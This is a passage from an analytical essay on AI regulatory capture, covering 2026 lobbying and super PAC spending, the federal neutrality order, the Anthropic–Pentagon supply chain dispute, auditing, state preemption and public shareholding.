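Specialized Frontiers is less reassuring for patients than its total suggests. If one company's data made its medical assistant much better than the rest, a drug maker would need to capture only that assistant, and competition among legal or programming assistants would not protect patients.

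The market in 2026 has features of more than one of these futures. Open models are close behind and consumers switch readily, as in the two futures where models are interchangeable. But two companies take in a large part of the revenue, and Anthropic keeps about half of its own after paying for computing. Gahntz considers the outcome unsettled, but points out that only Big AI would justify what investors are paying for the leading developers. Investors are therefore betting on the future in which control of a model is worth the most.

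## Does one regulator or one large buyer bring the single prize back?

Even if no developer wins the whole market, a country's government makes the rules for all the AI companies there and is often one of their largest customers. A lobby that lacks the resources to capture every system may only need to secure one rule that applies to all of them.

In the earlier example, a drug company would gain 45 by hiding a side effect, but silencing five providers would cost 50. Suppose a regulator can decide which side effects AI assistants may mention, and winning over that regulator costs 30. The company then gains 15 overall, and fifty assistants would protect patients no better than five. Planted websites can also influence many assistants at once, but a careful developer can ignore them, whereas a provider that ignores the regulator's rule risks a fine. Switching assistants doesn't help patients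 either, because the same rule applies to every assistant.

In other ways, rules are harder to capture. They are usually public, so patients' groups can oppose them and courts can strike them down. A rule that hides side effects would also help other drug makers, so each company might wait for another to pay for the lobbying. And a regulator that controls only the wording of drug labels is much less worth capturing than one that controls everything an assistant tells patients.

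A large customer can influence an AI system without making a rule. Suppose a ministry provides £5 million of a company's £100 million in annual sales and wants the company's assistant to favour its policies. If a separate version for the ministry costs £1 million, the company can build one and leave everyone else's assistant unchanged. If a separate version is impractical, the company will change the assistant for everyone as long as it loses less than £5 million in other sales by doing so. A ministry that provided £30 million of the sales could demand much bigger changes. *Misalignment by design*, from the free-market Competitive Enterprise Institute, describes subsidies and purchasing conditions as "regulatory dark matter" because they shape an industry without appearing in the usual counts of regulations.

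### What AI companies spend in Washington

Federal lobbying reports give a company's total spending for the quarter and list the issues it lobbied on, but they don't divide the money between issues. For OpenAI and Anthropic, the total is roughly what they spend on AI lobbying, since AI is their whole business. Axios' *Anthropic outspends OpenAI in biggest-ever lobbying quarter* (2026) reports that Anthropic spent $1.6 million and OpenAI $1 million in the first quarter of 2026. Quartz (2026) gives $1.97 million and $1.2 million for the second quarter. Project On Government Oversight's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026) reports that in the third quarter those two companies and the chip maker Nvidia together spent about $7.5 million, 61% more than a year earlier.

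The larger technology companies' lobbying totals cover much besides AI. Meta spent the most of them in the third quarter, $5.9 million, according to *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (Gold, 2026), but that figure includes every issue Meta lobbies on.

Estimates of AI lobbying alone are much higher, because many companies that don't develop models also care about AI policy. Bloomberg Government's *AI Influence Spending Booms, Signaling Monumental Clashes Ahead* puts Washington lobbyists' income from AI work at almost $130 million in 2025. *K-Street AI Spending Boom Fueled by Startups and Big Tech* (Oprysko, 2026) gives more than $53 million for the first quarter of 2026, up 36% from a year earlier. The two figures don't form a series, because the second implies about $39 million for early 2025, more than the "record" $37.2 million Bloomberg Government reported for the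 end of that year. Public Citizen's *Generative Influence* found that a quarter of all federal lobbyists worked on AI in 2025, though it counted anyone who had reported doing so once.

Companies have good reason to pay attention to Washington, because one government office can cut off every user of an AI model, which no competitor can do. In June 2026 the Commerce Department imposed export controls that took Anthropic's newest models offline. Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026) describes the scramble to negotiate that followed.

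AI interests spent more on elections than the leading developers spent on lobbying. Super PACs are committees that can spend unlimited sums on elections if they don't coordinate with candidates. Those funded by AI interests spent $79 million on 68 congressional seats in the 2026 elections, according to *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026). The largest network, Leading the Future, wants light regulation and a single national rulebook that overrides state laws. Its biggest donors include OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz. Its rival, Public First, wants stronger safeguards and has substantial backing from Anthropic.

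Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026) reports a larger figure, over $180 million, for what AI companies and a few rich individuals gave to political groups, including some that don't disclose their donors. The groups had not necessarily spent the money on congressional races. The Center campaigns for tighter limits on political money.

Alex Bores, who co-wrote New York's RAISE Act, a safety law for advanced AI, ran in a Democratic primary for Congress in June. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) calculates from official election filings that the two networks spent $21.3 million supporting or opposing him, out of $50.7 million on all the primaries. Stan's figures are slightly higher, with more than $8.1 million spent against Bores and about $15 million for him. If elections worked like the lottery model, he would have had about a 65% chance of winning.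 He lost to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety, so Leading the Future defeated its target without electing an opponent of safety rules.

The networks then mostly avoided competitive races. Sledge found that only 5% of their direct spending went to contested seats in the general election. The most Leading the Future spent on such a seat was $4.8 million, in support of Darline Graham, a Republican Senate candidate in South Carolina. Her opponent called her "Data Center Darline", and she lost. OpenAI's Sam Altman had said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

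The $79 million and everything OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia spent on federal lobbying in the first nine months of the year add up to about 0.6% of Anthropic's third-quarter revenue. Revenue isn't the same as rent, but spending this small still resembles the Tullock paradox, and voters again seem to be part of the explanation. They are much less likely to notice a clause in a procurement contract than a television advertisement about data centres, and Anthropic's second-quarter lobbying included defence procurement.

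### A rule about neutrality

In July 2025 President Trump signed an order called "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government", which sets two conditions for language models that federal agencies buy. A model must be "truth-seeking", which includes being accurate and acknowledging uncertainty. It must also be ideologically neutral, so its developer may not deliberately build in partisan judgments unless users ask for them or can readily see them. The order gives diversity, equity and inclusion as its example of an ideological dogma.

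In December 2025 guidance, the White House budget office told agencies to put these principles into their contracts. If a supplier breaks the terms and doesn't fix the problem, the agency can cancel the contract and charge the supplier for removing the system. Suppliers can show compliance by disclosing, for example, their standing instructions to the model and their test results. They don't normally have to hand over the model's weights.

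A government has good reason to want accurate systems, and disclosure could help outsiders find a slant like the one somebody gave Grok in May 2025. The order also says that the government should hesitate to regulate models in the private market. But somebody in the government has to decide what counts as neutral. A later administration could keep the same contracts and define neutrality the opposite way, and lobbies would have one office to persuade instead of several developers. The public's assistants may change too, depending on how much it costs a developer to keep a separate version for the government.

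Many buyers can also choose the same system without being ordered to. ChatGPT accounts for 88% of identifiable AI spending in Congress, according to House records cited in *Congress spends 88% of its AI budget on ChatGPT* (Stan, 2026). If someone slanted ChatGPT's answers about AI policy, the slant could reach many of the people who write the rules for OpenAI and its competitors.

### Anthropic and the Pentagon

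The Department of Defense, which now calls itself the Department of War, went much further than the order on neutrality. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes the events in detail. In July 2025 the department, which was already using a separate version of Claude for national security work called Claude Gov, awarded Anthropic an agreement worth up to $200 million over two years. That autumn it asked Anthropic to permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept those on mass surveillance of Americans and on lethal autonomous warfare. Both restrictions existed only in the contract, because Anthropic could neither see how the military used Claude nor block a particular use.

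In January 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" clause into every contract for AI services. At a meeting on 24 February he gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it didn't, he threatened to designate it a supply chain risk, a label Congress created to keep saboteurs out of military systems, or to use the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude without its usage restrictions. Anthropic refused. On 27 February Trump told every federal agency to stop using the company's products, and Hegseth declared that no military contractor could do any business with it.

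That last threat put far more money at stake than the contract did. Anthropic gave evidence, which the government did not rebut, that the measures would cost it several billion dollars of revenue in 2026. The whole agreement was worth $200 million at most, which is at most a tenth of that. According to *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*, the Justice Department took a narrower view of the measures in court, saying that contractors could still use Claude for work unrelated to the Department of War.

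Anthropic sued in two courts under two statutes. In California, Judge Rita Lin ruled in its favour on 27 August, finding that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for its public criticism. She pointed out that a senior official had told the company the day after the formal designation that they were "very close" to a deal. She also stressed that the department was free to choose another supplier.

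On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington ruled two to one that the Pentagon could label Anthropic a supply chain risk. The majority thought the department had reasonably feared that Anthropic might design Claude to refuse work the department considered necessary (Huamani 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. At a hearing in May, she had called the designation "a spectacular overreach by the government" (Bloomberg Government, *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*).

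The courts' accounts of the technology are easier to reconcile than their rulings. Lin found that Anthropic couldn't alter or shut down a model it had already delivered. But Anthropic trains the next one, and a buyer who can't fully inspect a model has to trust whoever trained it. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, Thayer (2026) sides with the Pentagon, arguing that a supplier of essential military systems creates uncertainty when it keeps control over lawful uses.

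The September ruling let the Pentagon keep Claude out of defence work, though Lin had rejected the wider ban. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, which was still open in mid-November, according to Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) thought the full court would probably agree to a rehearing, because it had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018.

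### Did OpenAI's deal help?

OpenAI made its own deal with the Pentagon within hours of Anthropic's punishment. The prospect of such a deal had already weakened Anthropic's position. Hegseth had told Anthropic in February that he had "many other vendors to choose from" who had never raised its concerns. Companies selling interchangeable systems compete on conditions as well as price. The buyer needs only one supplier to agree, so a company that insists on limits can lose the contract to one that doesn't.

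On paper, OpenAI's contract contained limits similar to those Anthropic had wanted. Anthropic's Dario Amodei called the safeguards "safety theater" in a memo to his staff. He isn't impartial, because OpenAI had just taken his customer, but the limits protect people only if somebody can enforce them.

Yet rivalry probably protected Anthropic. If Claude had been the only capable system, the government would have had a much stronger reason to compel Anthropic to supply it, as Hegseth had threatened to do. Anthropic could also afford to refuse because it had many other customers. The agreement was worth about $100 million a year, while Anthropic's total revenue was $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026. Having many buyers therefore mattered as much as having rival sellers. The attempt to make every military contractor boycott Anthropic was dangerous because it would have removed a large group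 of those buyers at once.

Employees of Anthropic's competitors OpenAI and Google also saw a threat to themselves and, acting in a personal capacity, filed a brief supporting Anthropic. Several technology trade associations filed another.

So plurality survived in that Anthropic could keep its own policy and stay in business. People whom a military AI system might watch or target gained much less, because they don't choose the supplier. They need limits on the buyer, such as a law against mass surveillance that covers any system the military uses.

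### Safety rules and barriers to entry

A law that binds every developer can also solve a problem that rivals can't solve on their own. In the race model, both teams would gain if both took full safety precautions, but neither could trust the other to keep a promise to do so. A regulator that inspected both teams and punished cheating would leave both better off. A company's support for regulation is therefore not in itself evidence of capture.

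In November 2026 Amodei, who had earlier called for a slowdown, proposed a law that would require frontier developers to assess risks, accept outside testing and let evaluators work inside the company. The government could block dangerous training runs. A company that built a much stronger model might also have to wait 60 to 90 days before using it to help build the next one. David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", according to Axios' *AI leaders beg* (December 2026).

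The R Street Institute's *The political economy of artificial intelligence* argues that legislators who lack expertise turn to the companies they want to regulate, and end up with "well-meaning guardrails that double as moats". Carney (2026) argues in *It's not 'regulatory capture' by the AI giants* that "capture" is the wrong word only because big business created the rules in the first place.

Rules can help large companies even if nobody intends it. In an earlier example, four developers each spent £10 billion on training and split £40 billion of income equally, so each just covered its costs. If a new law added £2 billion a year to each company's costs, each would lose £2 billion. Once one left, the remaining three would each take in £13.3 billion against costs of £12 billion, making a profit of £1.3 billion. Anyone seeking influence would also have one fewer company to win over.

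The parts of Amodei's plan would affect competition differently. The wait would first affect whichever company had the strongest model and give others time to catch up, so a leader that only wanted to keep out competitors would be unlikely to choose it. Testing and risk assessments cost a small developer about as much as a large one, so they could deter newcomers, although the plan covers only frontier developers. Lobbyists would be most tempted to target the power to block training. If a leading model earns £100 million a month more than it would after a rival caught up, an official who delays the rival for three months gives the leader £300 million. The import licences Krueger studied caused the most trouble of this kind where officials decided case by case, so published test thresholds would be safer than leaving decisions to officials' discretion.

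OpenAI's president and Anthropic backed opposing political networks in the elections, one favouring light regulation and the other stronger safeguards, so AI companies don't all seem to want strict rules to protect them from competitors. Altman supported Amodei's call in September, though, so the companies may be moving closer together. Either way, voters can judge a law by the competitors it excludes and the risks it reduces without knowing what Amodei wants.

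The government's own plan, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, is voluntary. Leading companies signed it with Trump on 29 September 2026. *What's In A Name?* (November 2026), by the law firm Arnold & Porter, explains that the accord covers AI in general because the administration now calls all AI "super intelligence". Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026) reports that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, so companies have to choose their auditors before they know the standards.

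The Accord is voluntary, so it excludes nobody from the market, but a company can abandon any commitment it finds too expensive. If federal agencies later bought AI only from companies that met the standards, the commitments would become more like a law, and lobbying the officials who wrote the standards would become more valuable.

### State laws or one federal law

American states can pass their own AI laws unless Congress overrides them, which is called preemption. Suppose a developer sells one version of its model nationwide, so the model has to comply with every state's law. Suppose also that winning over a state costs a lobby $2 million and winning over Congress costs $30 million. The table shows the cost of adding a restriction and of removing one that every government in charge already imposes.

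| Who regulates AI | Adding a restriction | Removing a restriction |
|---|---|---|
| The 50 states | $2 million | $100 million |
| Congress alone | $30 million | $30 million |
| Both | $2 million | $130 million |

Preemption makes it easier to remove a safety rule and harder to add any rule, so it suits industry groups that want fewer rules, such as Leading the Future. But state laws don't protect people from every lobby. A drug company that wanted assistants to stop mentioning cheaper generic medicines would need to persuade only one state if the developer then changed its model for the whole country. It would gain much less if developers could vary their models by state.

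Following 50 different laws also costs money, and a large company can spread that cost over more customers, so the cost can be a barrier to entry for smaller companies. This is a serious argument for a national standard. Yet the Competitive Enterprise Institute, which wants much less regulation, prefers competition between states to national rules, because a single national authority could later become much more intrusive.

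One compromise is a federal minimum that states can exceed. A lobby that weakened the federal law would still face stricter laws in some states. Congress could also override state laws only on particular subjects, such as tests for catastrophic risks, and leave consumer protection to the states.

### Several auditors with narrow powers

Having many auditors helps only if developers can't choose among them freely. Suppose there are five auditing firms, and two of them would overlook a dangerous fault. If a developer knows which two they are, it will hire one of them. If a regulator assigns one firm at random, the fault gets through 40% of the time. If the regulator assigns two at random and both must approve the model, the fault gets through only 10% of the time, because both firms would have to overlook it.

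Requiring two approvals resembles Laffont and Martimort's separation of regulators. It has the drawbacks of any system that requires several permits, but these may be worth accepting when a failure would harm outsiders. Auditors also have less reason to please a developer if they are paid from a common fund than if they hope the developer will hire them again.

A regulator with narrow powers is less worth capturing. An agency that can only test whether a model helps people make biological weapons has little to offer a drug company that wants more prescriptions. Brennan and Buchanan similarly wanted to restrict the central government to protection and a tax to pay for it. But officials can stretch a narrow power. Lin found that Congress had meant the supply chain statute in her case to cover sabotage by an adversary, and that Anthropic did not fit the definition. The appeals court let Hegseth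 use a related statute against Anthropic for the same refusal. Keeping a mandate narrow therefore depends on judges enforcing its limits.

### If the government owned shares

Some politicians and companies want the public to share directly in AI's profits, for example by having the government own part of each company. The Competitive Enterprise Institute opposes treating the gains from AI as a collective resource, an approach it attributes to Trump, OpenAI and Senator Bernie Sanders. The Open Markets Institute, which campaigns against monopolies, calls government stakes in AI companies "fundamentally unworkable" in *The Corner Newsletter* (2026).

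Public shares would return some of the rent to the people who pay it. If AI companies earned £20 billion in rent and the government owned 10% of each, the public would receive £2 billion. The danger is that the government would then own part of every competitor. Suppose one company could gain £10 million by cutting its price, while its rival would lose £12 million. The company's other shareholders would want the cut. The government would gain £1 million from one holding and lose £1.2 million from the other, so as a shareholder it would prefer no cut.

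A tax on profits gives the government the same mixed interest as owning shares, since it collects more when all the companies earn more, but a tax doesn't come with votes. If the government's shares carried votes, whoever controlled them could press every company to raise prices or favour the party in power, and capturing that one shareholder could be almost as valuable as capturing a single planner. Shares without votes would avoid this problem, and giving each company's shares to a separate fund with its own trustees would partly avoid it, but the government would still lose income whenever it enforced a rule that reduced the industry's profits.
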